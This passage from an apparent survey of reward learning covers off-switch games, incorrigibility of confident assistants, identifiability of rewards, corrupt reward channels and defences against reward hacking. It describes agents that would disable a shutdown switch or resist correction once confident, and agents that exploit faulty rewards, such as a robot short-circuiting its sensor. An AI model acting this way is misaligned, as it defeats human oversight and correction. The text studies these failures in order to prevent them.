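A person can also supply evidence by working alongside the agent. In an *assistance game*, a human and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where aᴴ and aᴿ are their actions and θ describes the goal. The human knows θ, while the assistant starts with only a probability distribution over it. Since the assistant's return depends on the true θ, it benefits from learning about the goal by watching the human. For a fixed human policy, the assistant faces a POMDP in which θ is part of the hidden state. Fern and colleagues introduced such games in 2014 as "hidden-goal MDPs", and Hadfield-Menell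 and colleagues in 2016 as "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning", or CIRL.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used this framework to ask when a robot would let a person switch it off. A robot that takes its reward for granted usually has a reason to disable the switch, since it can't achieve anything while it is off. In their game, the robot has a plan with utility U for the person, who knows U although the robot does not. The robot has three options:

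- carry out the plan at once, bypassing the person;
- switch itself off, for a utility of 0;
- propose the plan and wait, so that the person can either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose that the robot thinks U is 4 with probability 0.75 and −6 with probability 0.25. Acting at once has an expected utility of 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 6 = 1.5. If the person always decides correctly, waiting is worth 0.75 × 4 = 3, because the person stops the plan whenever it is harmful. The robot therefore gains 1.5 by leaving the switch alone. In general, the gain from waiting is

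Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max(E[U], 0),

where π(U) is the probability that the person allows the plan. With a perfectly rational person, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that the plan could be either good or bad.

This result requires the person's decision to depend on U. If the robot treats being switched off as a random event, waiting is never better than the better of the other two options. The person must also be reliable enough. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

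*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the calculation to any belief about U and any pattern of human error. If the person in the example decides correctly with probability q, waiting is worth 3q − 1.5(1 − q), which is better than acting at once only if q is above two thirds. If the robot becomes 99% sure that the plan is good, acting at once is worth 3.90, and waiting for a person who always decides correctly adds only 0.06. The robot then waits only if the person is right more than 98.5% of the time.

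Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a formula for a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C).

Here π′(U) is how steeply the chance of approval rises with U, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the person's decisions track U. The second term is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random.

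In the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, so designers cannot simply make it as unsure as possible. Extra uncertainty gave the robot more reason to wait but made it worse at choosing which plan to propose, especially when it had many.

### What happens when the agent becomes confident

As an assistant learns about the goal, it becomes more certain and has less reason to defer to the person. Critics call this the problem of *fully updated deference*. It may do little harm if the assistant has learned the right goal, but an assistant that is confident of the wrong one will treat an attempt to switch it off as the person's mistake.

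Ryan Carey argues in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) that an off switch is a last resort for when something has gone wrong, so it should not depend on the designers having made no critical errors in the reward or the agent's initial beliefs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related gap. In their game, the robot can learn about U only from the person's decision. A robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

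They also offer a partial reply. Even a robot that knows exactly what the person values still has a reason to listen, but only as long as the person knows something relevant that the robot does not.

Another reply is that perfect obedience is the wrong goal. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) recounts, Milli and colleagues showed that when people make mistakes, an agent that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that follows orders literally. This defends disobedience by an agent with a good model of the person, so it doesn't address Carey's concern about agents whose model is bad.

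*Human Control* (2023) proves that an assistance-game agent will shut down when it should under four conditions, including that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows everything the person has observed. Carey proposes a small, verified module that can override the rest of the system, and an agent with no incentive to remove that module even if its reward and beliefs are wrong. Carey thinks such a system could fit within the CIRL framework, but the proposal is a list of requirements, not a working design. Uncertainty about the goal gives an agent an incentive to accept correction, but that incentive is weakest when the agent's reward or beliefs are wrong and shutdown is most needed as a last resort.

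A confident assistant can resist correction even without an off switch. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a person and a robot have stacked two blocks, and each will add one more. Goal A requires both new blocks to go at the side, while goal B requires one at the side and one on top.

The person wants A and places a block at the side. That is the only correct move for A but one of two for B. If the robot assumes that the person ignores its reactions, its belief in A rises from b to

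b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b).

Starting from 0.2, the robot's belief in goal A rises only to 0.33, so it still favours B and puts its block on top. If the person had started on top, they still could not have reached goal A. Once the robot is more than two thirds sure of B, nothing the person does can lead to A.

The problem disappears if the robot assumes people choose their moves to be informative. Someone who wanted B could have made that clear by starting on top, so the robot can infer A from a block at the side. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove this reasoning leads to the best possible joint behaviour when every goal has its own signal and signalling doesn't reduce the reward. But a person who wants B and starts at the side without thinking about signals will get the wrong structure.

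*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes the more basic objection that an assistance game allows for doubt about which utility function a person has but assumes that the person has one. If some values have no common measure, as the first section discussed, more observation could make the assistant confident in a utility function that doesn't describe the person.

### Scaling up to Minecraft

For years, researchers could solve assistance games with only about ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduces one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. A person and an assistant build a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, but only the person can see the plan. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1, and each incorrect one earns −1. The plans come from houses that people had built, with separate sets for training and testing.

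PPO, the standard algorithm from earlier sections, produced assistants that barely helped. Early in training, most of an assistant's guesses are wrong, so it learns to do almost nothing. One fix was to reward the assistant only for the blocks it placed. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might learn to stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself. Even with this change and one other, the best PPO assistant built only 7% of the house.

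AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from acting on the prediction. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AssistanceZero's network predicts which block belongs in each cell and what the person will do next, and the search uses these predictions to compare possible actions.

Training also needs a simulated person. Models that only maximised reward completed about 80% of a house in three minutes, compared with 25% for the human participants. The researchers got the best results with a model that combined search with imitation of 18 recorded sessions from five people, which completed 26% in the same time.

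The table shows how well different assistants helped that simulated person build unfamiliar houses. The pretrained assistant predicts a builder's next action, much as code-completion tools predict what a programmer will type next. The fine-tuned one also imitates an expert human assistant.

| Assistant | Person's building actions | House completed | Built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | 90.0% | – |
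| Pretrained | 240 | 89.8% | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 241 | 90.4% | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 92.6% | 26.0% |

Sixteen real people then each built a house alone and with each of three assistants, in random order. On a five-point scale, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. When AssistanceZero made a wall too high and the person removed a block or two, it often removed the other extra blocks.

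Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare AssistanceZero with an assistant trained on human preferences, because single building moves are hard to judge. More importantly, AssistanceZero still relies on a ground-truth reward during training. The simulator has every plan and scores every block correctly, and the network learns to predict the goal from those plans. After training, the assistant has to manage without the plans, like the mining robot. The method therefore handles uncertainty about which goal a person has, if the designers can write down a realistic range of goals and score each one.

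*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms that let a human and an assistant both learn near-optimal policies over repeated rounds of simpler games.

Laidlaw and colleagues also sketch a version for language models. The hidden goal would be a written task description, one model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task by the end of the conversation. The assistant would have a reason to ask clarifying questions and would earn no reward for fooling the simulated user. But the judge's verdict would be a proxy reward, so the assistant could still learn to exploit any mistake the judge makes consistently.

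## What behaviour and feedback cannot reveal about a reward

The assistants in the previous section learn what people want by watching them, which works only if different goals lead to different behaviour. No amount of testing on Alice's lava-free map could reveal her view of lava. A similar problem arises even in environments with no unfamiliar features, because many reward functions explain the same choices equally well. *Identifiability* concerns whether unlimited data of the available kind could single out the true reward.

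### Different rewards, same behaviour

Suppose Maya walks to work every morning. Going straight to the office gives her a reward of 4. Stopping at a café gives her a reward of 1 on arrival, and walking on from there to the office gives her another 4. With a discount factor of 0.9, the café route returns 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, so she takes it. An observer who knows the map and the discount factor tries to work out her rewards from her choices.

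One obstacle is *positive scaling*. If every reward were ten times as large, the returns would be 46 and 40, and Maya would still stop at the café. Occasional mistakes can help the observer here. In the *Boltzmann* model, the probability that a person takes action a in state s is proportional to

exp(β Q(s, a)),

where Q(s, a) is the expected return that Q-learning estimates, and β measures how reliably the person picks better actions. With β = 1, Maya takes the café route 65% of the time. Doubling her rewards raises this to 77%, but halving β as well brings it back to 65%. The observer therefore has to know β to learn the scale.

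Potential-based shaping can hide the true reward too. If the café has a potential of 100 and home and the office have a potential of zero, reaching the café earns 1 + 0.9 × 100 = 91, and walking on earns 4 − 100 = −96. The return is still 91 − 0.9 × 96 = 4.6. Maya would take the same route whether she mildly enjoys the café or loves arriving and hates leaving.

*Redistribution over next states* is possible when an action has a random outcome. Suppose there is also a bus, which is equally likely to drop Maya at the café or at the office. She earns 103 if the ride ends at the café and −97 if it ends at the office, an average of 3. From the café she still walks on, which adds 0.5 × 0.9 × 4 = 1.8 on average, so the bus has an expected return of 4.8 and she takes it. Swapping the 103 and the −97 leaves the average at 3, so her behaviour doesn't change.

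Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, in a given environment, two rewards rank all policies the same way if and only if some combination of scaling, shaping and redistribution turns one into the other. If Maya follows the Boltzmann model with a known β, unlimited observation of her behaviour leaves only shaping and redistribution undetermined. The same is true of the *maximum causal entropy* model, in which people maximise their return plus a bonus for varied actions.

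Someone who always makes the best choice reveals less about their reward than someone who sometimes makes a worse one. If Maya always takes the bus, the observer can't tell which walking route she prefers. If she walked on a few mornings, the routes she took would give some indication.

Comparisons can reveal more than demonstrations, depending on what people compare. If Maya compares whole journeys from home to the office, shaping changes every discounted total by the same amount, so her answers can't reveal it. If she instead compares a clip of the walk to the café with a clip of the direct walk to the office, the rewards are 1 and 4 without shaping, and 91 and 4 with it. Her answer then shows which reward function is right, provided she judges only what happens in the clips. Asking whether she prefers bus rides that end at the café or at the office would likewise resolve the ambiguity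 caused by redistribution.

### When the environment changes

This ambiguity does not affect planning in the original environment, because all these rewards rank policies the same way there. But it can matter a great deal after a small change to the environment. Suppose a new timetable raises the chance that the bus stops at the café from 50% to 51%. With 103 for the café and −97 for the office, the return from the bus rises from 4.8 to 6.84. With the numbers swapped, it falls to 2.84, well below the 4.6 from walking via the café. An assistant that plans Maya's journeys would therefore choose the bus under the first reward and walking under the second.

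Shaping causes no trouble when the timetable changes, because the guarantee of Ng and colleagues holds for any dynamics, provided the discount stays the same. If the discount changes to 0.91, the café route returns 4.64 with Maya's original rewards but only 3.64 with the shaped ones, which is less than the return from going straight to the office. Scaling is safe whether the timetable or the discount changes, but the scale matters if the assistant has to weigh the inferred reward against something else, such as the bus fare.

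Skalse and Abate give an example with a larger change. On a slippery grid, a step to the right is equally likely to go straight, diagonally up or diagonally down. Two rewards favour moving right on this grid, but one of them favours moving left when the floor is dry.

Their general result measures the distance between rewards on a scale from 0 (the same ranking of policies) to 1 (the opposite ranking). A small distance guarantees that optimising one reward sacrifices little of the other. They prove that after any change in the dynamics, however small, every set of rewards that behaviour could not tell apart contains pairs at distance 1. The same holds for any change in the discount, as long as actions affect what happens next.

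Rewards such as 103 and −97 look contrived, and an observer might reasonably rule them out. Assuming that rewards depend only on the current state and action, not on the outcome, eliminates redistribution when it is used alone. However, some combinations of shaping and redistribution still produce rewards of this form. Watching the same person in several environments can also reduce the ambiguity, as *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) showed. Maya's first few mornings under the new timetable would show which bus reward was hers.

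### When the model of the person is wrong

So far, the observer has known how Maya's choices depend on her rewards. In practice, the observer has to assume a *behavioural model* of how they do, and the model is *misspecified* if it is wrong. Skalse and Abate worked out which of these errors an inference method can tolerate, given unlimited data.

| Assumed model | Still finds the full ranking of policies if | Still finds the best policies if |
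|---|---|---|
| Perfectly optimal | Never finds it, except in trivial cases | The model is exactly right |
| Boltzmann | Only β is wrong | The best actions are the most likely ones and every action has some chance |
| Maximum causal entropy | Only the weight on variety is wrong | The weight on variety is wrong, and in some other cases with no simple description |

An observer who needs only the best policy can therefore tolerate a fair amount of error in the Boltzmann model. Maya might take the best of three routes 40% of the time and each of the others 30% of the time, however bad they are. Her choices don't fit the Boltzmann formula, which ties a route's probability to its value, but the inference would still find the best route.

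None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount or a wrong model of the environment. Suppose, ignoring the bus, that the observer thinks Maya's discount is 0.91 when it is really 0.9. A reward of −90.04 for reaching the café and 104 for walking on gives a return of 4.6 at 0.91, so it fits her behaviour exactly. At her real discount the return is 3.56, and an agent that planned with this reward would skip the café. Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny error of this kind makes it impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5, which is already very large.

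This matters in practice because researchers often choose the discount somewhat arbitrarily, and because people don't seem to discount by a constant factor. Behavioural studies suggest that they discount *hyperbolically*, steeply over short delays and much less steeply over long ones. In a follow-up, *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2025), Skalse and Abate found that the behaviour of such agents is generally not enough to identify the right policy.

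Small errors in observed behaviour can also produce large mistakes. If Maya is almost indifferent between two routes, a slight sampling error can reverse her apparent preference. Requiring rewards to be reasonably large does not help, because shaping can produce large rewards that have no effect on her choices.

All these results concern worst-case guarantees, and a method may do much better on typical problems. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human Irrationality*, found that wrong models of behaviour could lead to large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrank as the models improved.

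### Choosing among the rewards that fit

An agent that cannot identify the true reward still has to use some reward. Most algorithms pick one that fits the data by a fairly arbitrary rule. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing it according to its purpose. In their framework, each piece of feedback consists of data and an assumption that connects the data to the true reward. The *feasible set* 𝓕 contains every reward that is consistent with all the feedback. For a given application, d(r; r′) is the error that results from using r when the true reward is r′. The best choice is then the reward that minimises the worst-case error:

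r̂ = argmin over r of [ max over r′ in 𝓕 of d(r; r′) ].

For example, suppose a driver who is late drives at 100 km/h where the limit is 50, and we want to predict the driver's speed on a day with time to spare. Under one feasible reward the driver still drives at 100 km/h, and under the other the driver slows to 50 km/h when not late. Picking either one risks an error of 50 km/h. A reward that predicts 75 km/h limits the error to 25 km/h, although it is certainly not the driver's true reward.

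This method can at most halve the worst-case error when the error behaves like an ordinary distance. In planning, the error may not behave this way, and the gain can be larger. Suppose a robot must choose between A, B and C. Under one feasible reward, A and B are worth 1 and C is worth nothing. Under the other, B and C are worth 1 and A is worth nothing. A robot that adopts the first reward might choose A and earn nothing if the second is true. A reward that favours B alone avoids any loss under either feasible reward, even though it is not in the feasible set itself.

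Lazzati and Metelli tested the method on a simulated road, using six pieces of feedback to estimate how much better one driving policy was than another. The feedback was consistent with any difference between −0.62 and 1.02, so it could not show which policy was better. The method estimated the difference at 0.20, and the true value was 0.39. The estimate's worst-case error was 0.82, half that of an arbitrary choice from the range. The method assumes that the true reward is in the feasible set, and a wrong model of behaviour can exclude it.

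### Can simplicity separate preferences from mistakes?

Instead of assuming a behavioural model, an observer could try to learn the model and the reward together, and choose the simplest combination that explains everything the person does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, argue that this cannot work. They divide an explanation into a reward R and a *planner* p, which is a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The explanation fits if p(R) = π, where π is the person's complete policy. Whatever Maya does, at least three explanations fit:

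- She is perfectly rational, and her reward is 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else.
- She always does what is worst for her, and her reward is −1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else.
- She follows π whatever her reward is, and her reward is zero everywhere.

These explanations predict the same behaviour in every possible situation, so no further observation can show which is correct. But if Maya keeps going to the café, the first gives an assistant a reason to help her get there, the second a reason to keep her away, and the third no reason to do either.

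Preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A sensible explanation consists of Maya's real preferences and her real biases. Running its planner on its reward produces π, and a few more lines of code turn π into any of the three explanations above. Those three explanations are therefore never much more complex than the sensible one. They may well be simpler, because their programs don't have to specify which parts of π come from preferences and which from biases.

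One reply is that modest assumptions about people are enough, such as the assumption that they take their best actions most often. This rules out the explanation in which Maya always does what is worst for her. It also rules out the zero reward, under which all actions are equally good, unless she chooses completely at random. Skalse and Abate's result on the Boltzmann model shows that this assumption is enough to find the best policies in the original environment, provided that every action has some chance of being chosen.

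However, the assumption treats a person's most common choice in each situation as the best one. This filters out occasional slips, but it also counts habits as preferences. If a smoker lights a cigarette after most meals, the observer will conclude that the smoker wants to smoke after meals. The smoker may say that smoking is a mistake, but trusting the statement over the behaviour requires another assumption.

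Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, tested an algorithm that learns a person's systematic biases from data. It first learns how the person plans from their behaviour on tasks with known rewards, then uses this to infer the rewards of new tasks, assuming the biases stay the same. Learning the biases could work better than assuming the wrong ones, but the algorithm needed an approximate planner, and the errors this introduced outweighed the benefit.

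Armstrong and Mindermann are right that simplicity alone is not enough to infer a reward from behaviour, although fairly weak assumptions rule out the most absurd explanations of that behaviour. Systematic mistakes remain the hard case, because the observer's assumptions determine what counts as a mistake.

### Training a new policy on a learned reward

Researchers usually test a learned reward by looking at the policy that trained alongside it. That policy may behave well even if the reward model is badly wrong about situations the policy no longer enters. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, used a stricter test called *relearning*, in which they froze the learned reward and trained a new policy on it from scratch. They generated the comparisons for the reward model from a known true reward, so they could measure the true return of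 both policies.

In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot learns to run. McKinney and colleagues varied how long the original policy trained during reward learning, up to 8 million steps, while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. Longer training improved the original policy but worsened new policies trained from scratch on the learned reward, based on 50 runs for each setting. With 8 million steps, most of the clips used for comparisons showed the robot already running well, whereas with 1 million they covered a much wider range of performance. The researchers suggest that a reward model trained mostly on clips of good running can't guide a policy that hasn't yet learned to run, although they saw no significant effect of this kind in small gridworlds.

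A different problem appeared in one of those gridworlds, where two rooms were joined by a doorway and the agent earned a reward for staying in the inner one. The original policies rarely left that room, so the data included little from the outer room, where the reward model sometimes predicted very high rewards. Some of the new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. When the researchers averaged five reward models, every new policy did at least as well as the original one. The original policies performed about the same with one model or five, so testing only those policies would not have revealed the difference.

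As with the plant-watering robot, using several reward models helps only if they make different mistakes. The experiments were small, and the researchers caution that similar failures in Atari games may have other causes.

Checking the reward model's accuracy on held-out data is not enough either. Suppose the usual action has a true reward of 1, and a rare action, which makes up one in a thousand examples, has a true reward of 0. A reward model that is right about the usual action but predicts 10 for the rare one has an average error of only 0.01. But a policy trained on it will choose the rare action every time and get a true reward of 0.

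In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove that a sufficiently low average error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed level of error there are realistic data sets that still allow high regret. How low the error must be depends on how well the data cover the available actions. In the example, the average error would have to be below 0.001 to rule out the bad policy, or below 0.000001 if the rare action appeared only once in a million examples.

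## How hard to optimise a reward that may be wrong

Better data can reduce the errors in a reward, and an agent can also limit the damage from those errors by checking its reward against other evidence or optimising it less hard.

### When some states give false readings

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, describe a household robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum. They model such cases as a *corrupt reward MDP*, in which every state has, on a scale from 0 to 1, a true reward Ṙ(s) and an *observed reward*, which is what the agent receives:

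R̂(s) = Cₛ(Ṙ(s)).

The corruption function Cₛ can differ from state to state. In the shower it turns every true reward into 1, and where the sensor works it changes nothing. The agent knows neither the true rewards nor the corruption function. The same model covers programming mistakes, deliberate tampering, and a well-known boat-racing agent that circled a lagoon hitting the same targets and lost every race. These errors are systematic, so they don't average out.

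A *no-free-lunch theorem* shows that an agent needs some further assumption. Suppose that the possible rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and that the agent can't rule out any true reward function or any corruption function. Then for every policy π, starting state and length of time,

worst-case regret of π ≥ ½ × the highest worst-case regret of any policy.

The best policy can therefore do no more than halve the worst-case regret of the worst one.

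The proof pairs every world with a mirror world, where a state with true reward r has true reward 1 − r and the corruption function changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent behaves identically in both worlds because it can't tell them apart, and its true rewards in the two add up to 1 on every step. Its regrets in the two worlds then add up to the gap between the best and worst possible returns, so at least one regret is at least half that gap. If the robot leaves the shower and bakes cakes, it does badly in the world where the reward for cakes is false and the reward for showering is real.

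An agent could treat the observed reward as evidence about the true reward, as in inverse reward design. Everitt and colleagues prove that even this agent can fail almost completely in an easy environment. In their example, the agent can reach any state and stay there, most states have a decent true reward, and only two are corrupt. Suppose ten states show rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. Once the agent has visited them all, it has nothing more to learn, so it settles in the state it thinks is best, say the one showing 1.0. But the same observations are consistent with a world in which that state is worth 0.1 and the state showing 0.1 is worth 1. In that world, the agent gets 0.9 less than it could on every step after it settles. This is a worst case, and a Bayesian agent still gets the best average result over the worlds it considers possible, weighted by how likely it thinks they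 are, but that doesn't guarantee a good result in the unlikely ones.

### Asking about a state from somewhere else

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so the robot has no way to check the false reward it observes in the shower. With *decoupled feedback*, an agent can learn about one state while in another. For example, while in the kitchen, the robot could ask someone whether it should be standing in the shower.

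Suppose that the agent receives corrupt reward reports in at most k states. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent that can reach every state can learn the true reward function if it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2k different states. In the second case, a majority vote among the reports gives the true reward. The agent's average regret then falls to zero over time.

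Suppose at most one of two states is corrupt. If the reports received in each state give a reward of 0 for the first state and 1 for the second, both values must be right, because a mistake would require both states to be corrupt. An ordinary agent observes each state's reward only while in that state. If it sees a 0 in the first and a 1 in the second, the true rewards could be 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1, because either observation could be corrupt.

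According to Everitt and colleagues, a supervisor's evaluations could meet the condition if the agent received them in a secure laboratory. Stories about human values that the agent can hear almost anywhere could also meet it. Watching a person act is a borderline case, because an action mostly reveals the value of nearby states. In one example, an assistant misperceives a person's actions in one state and wrongly concludes that the person wants to be there.

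The vote protects against faults that depend on where the agent is. It does not help if the supervisor wrongly believes that a state is good, because every report then repeats the mistake.

### Quantilisation

Without such feedback, the agent can choose less greedily. *New paper* (2015), a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced a method for this by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor. It gives the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. A maximiser will choose the most profitable strategy even if that strategy causes a crash.

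A *quantiliser* instead starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the strategies of human traders. It ranks the actions by proxy reward and draws one at random from the best fraction q of the distribution. If P₀(a) is the trusted probability of action a, the quantiliser's probability P(a) is P₀(a)/q for actions inside that fraction and zero for those outside it. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. For any harm c(a) that is never negative, the expected harm is therefore

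Σ P(a) c(a) ≤ Σ (P₀(a)/q) c(a) = (1/q) × the expected harm under the trusted distribution.

Limiting the expected harm doesn't require knowing which actions are harmful. Suppose one in a million of the traders' strategies would cause a crash costing £10 billion, so the expected harm is £10,000 per strategy. With q = 0.01, a quantiliser would cause a crash with probability at most one in 10,000, for an expected harm of at most £1 million, whereas a maximiser could cause the crash with certainty.

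A smaller q allows a higher proxy reward but more harm. *When to use quantilization* recounts that Taylor also proved that no other method achieves a higher expected proxy reward under the same cap on how much more likely any action may become.

The bound is useful only if harmful strategies are rare enough in the trusted distribution. If 1% of the traders' strategies are harmful and these are also the most profitable, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 picks a harmful one every time. The cap also applies to each choice separately, so ten choices with q = 0.01 can make a particular sequence up to 100¹⁰ times as likely as under the trusted distribution. An agent whose actions could do harm in combination should therefore quantilise over whole plans. If good strategies are very rare in the trusted distribution, the quantiliser will rarely pick them.

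Everitt and colleagues adapt the idea to corrupt rewards. Their agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. With δ = 0.6 in the ten-state example, it picks from five states, and its average true reward is (0.6 + 0.7 + 0.8 + 0.9 + 0.1)/5 = 0.62, compared with 0.1 for the Bayesian agent. If k of n states are corrupt and high rewards are common enough, the best choice of δ keeps the regret per step below

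1 − (1 − √(k/n))²,

which is about 0.06 when one state in a thousand is corrupt.

They tested this on a 25-cell grid with one corrupt cell that showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. Goal cells were worth 0.9 and empty cells 0.1. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps. "Softmax" is a version of Q-learning that chooses actions at random but favours those with higher estimated values.

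| Goal cells | Q-learning | Softmax | Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

The theory gives δ = 0.8 for this grid. This value worked best with four goal cells but almost failed with one, where high rewards were much rarer than the theory assumes. Results also varied widely between runs, because an agent that picks the corrupt cell stays there. A more general version handles environments where the agent can't earn a high reward by staying in one place, but it must evaluate every possible policy, so Everitt and colleagues call it unsuitable for practical use.

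### A small error that reverses behaviour

Quantilisation doesn't use any information about how good the proxy is. A proxy can look excellent, though, and still be dangerous to maximise. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes, gives an example with three states:

- In the common state, the reward is 0. Choosing "move" leads to the middle state with a small probability ε on each step.
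- In the middle state, the reward is −1. Choosing "move" leads to the goal.
- At the goal, the reward is a large number M, and the agent then returns to the common state.

Choosing "stay" keeps the agent in the common or middle state. Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. An agent that always moves on takes 102 steps per round trip on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step.

Now suppose the designer notices that the middle state leads to the goal and gives it a reward of M/20 = 5 instead of −1. The average proxy reward per step is then 105/102, or about 1.03, for the round trip and 5 for staying in the middle state. An agent that maximises the proxy therefore stays there, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible.

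The designer mistakenly rewarded a means as if it were an end. Under potential-based shaping, the agent would get a bonus for entering the middle state but not for every step it spent there. Van Roy describes a similar failure in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent trained on human comparisons got stuck at the top of a ladder on the way to a key. People had presumably preferred clips that showed progress towards the key, and the reward model rewarded that progress as an end in itself.

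### Penalties for leaving a trusted policy

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) call a reward function an *r-correlated proxy* if it has a correlation of r > 0 with the true reward over the states and actions that a trusted *base policy* visits. They define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and getting less true reward than the base policy does. Requiring a positive correlation excludes functions that were never sensible proxies, such as the negative of the true reward, but the proxy can still be very wrong for states and actions that the base policy rarely visits.

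In the three-state example, suppose the base policy chooses between "move" and "stay" at random. It spends 200 of every 203 steps in the common state, two in the middle and one at the goal, and earns 0.48 per step. The correlation between the two rewards is 0.996, yet maximising the proxy reduces the true reward to −1.

The remedy is a penalty for spending time in different places from the base policy. Let μ₀(s) be the share of time that the base policy spends in state s, and μ(s) the new policy's share. The *chi-squared divergence* between them is

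χ² = Σ μ(s)²/μ₀(s) − 1.

In general the sum runs over pairs of states and actions, but states are enough here because the rewards depend only on them. If each gain is measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)].

The proxy is the sum of a part proportional to the true reward and a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward under the base policy. Changing where the agent spends its time can raise the remainder's average by at most √χ² times its standard deviation. The penalty subtracts the most that this increase could add to the proxy gain. A stronger correlation between the proxy and the true reward leaves a smaller remainder, so a smaller penalty is enough.

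In the example, always moving on has a χ² of only 0.005. The bound guarantees an improvement of at least 0.45 per step over the base policy, and the actual improvement is 0.49. Staying in the middle state has a χ² of about 100, and the bound allows a loss of up to 1.48, which is almost exactly the true loss. An agent that compares these two policies by their guaranteed gains will choose always moving on.

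Developers of language models already use a related penalty, which limits how far the model's action probabilities move from the original model's, as measured by *KL divergence*. Laidlaw and colleagues argue for comparing where policies spend their time instead, because a single unusual action, such as opening a door, can lead to a room that the trusted policy never enters. They also argue for using chi-squared divergence, which penalises rare states more heavily. For staying in the middle state, the KL divergence is only 4.6.

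They tested the penalties on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and a language model trained on human preferences. In all four settings, maximising the proxy without a penalty led to less true reward than the base policy. Penalising differences in where the agent spent its time gave better results than penalising differences in its actions. In some settings, every penalty on actions either failed to prevent reward hacking or left little room for improvement. The chi-squared version was also less sensitive to the size of the penalty.

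The method needs a reasonable base policy and a separate network to estimate the divergence. Designers can't calculate r without knowing the true reward. The method also discourages good strategies that the base policy almost never tries.

### Discounting uncertain rewards

A penalty on distance applies to an unfamiliar state even if its reward is clear. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, instead reduces the score of actions whose value is uncertain. The agent keeps several value estimates, trained from different starting points, and also has ratings from several annotators. It picks the action with the highest

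J = μ / (1 + λ(ασₘ + βσₕ)),

where μ is the average estimate, σₘ the spread of the estimates and σₕ the spread of the ratings. The constants λ, α and β set the strength of the discount. With λ = 1 and α = β = 0.5, an action with an average of 10 and spreads of 1 and 3 scores 10/3, or about 3.3. An action with an average of 5 and spreads of 0.2 scores 5/1.2, or about 4.2, so the agent prefers it. Unlike risk-averse planning, the method doesn't need a set of candidate reward functions.

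Singha tested the discounting agent on grids containing a goal with a reward of 10 and traps that showed a reward of 4 but did harm. On the smallest grid, ordinary Q-learning visited the trap about 16 times per episode, and its observed return was 57.8 while its true return was −19.8. The discounting agent almost never visited the trap, and had an observed return of 9.1 and a true return of −4.0. Agents that estimated uncertainty without acting on it still visited the trap about 14 times.

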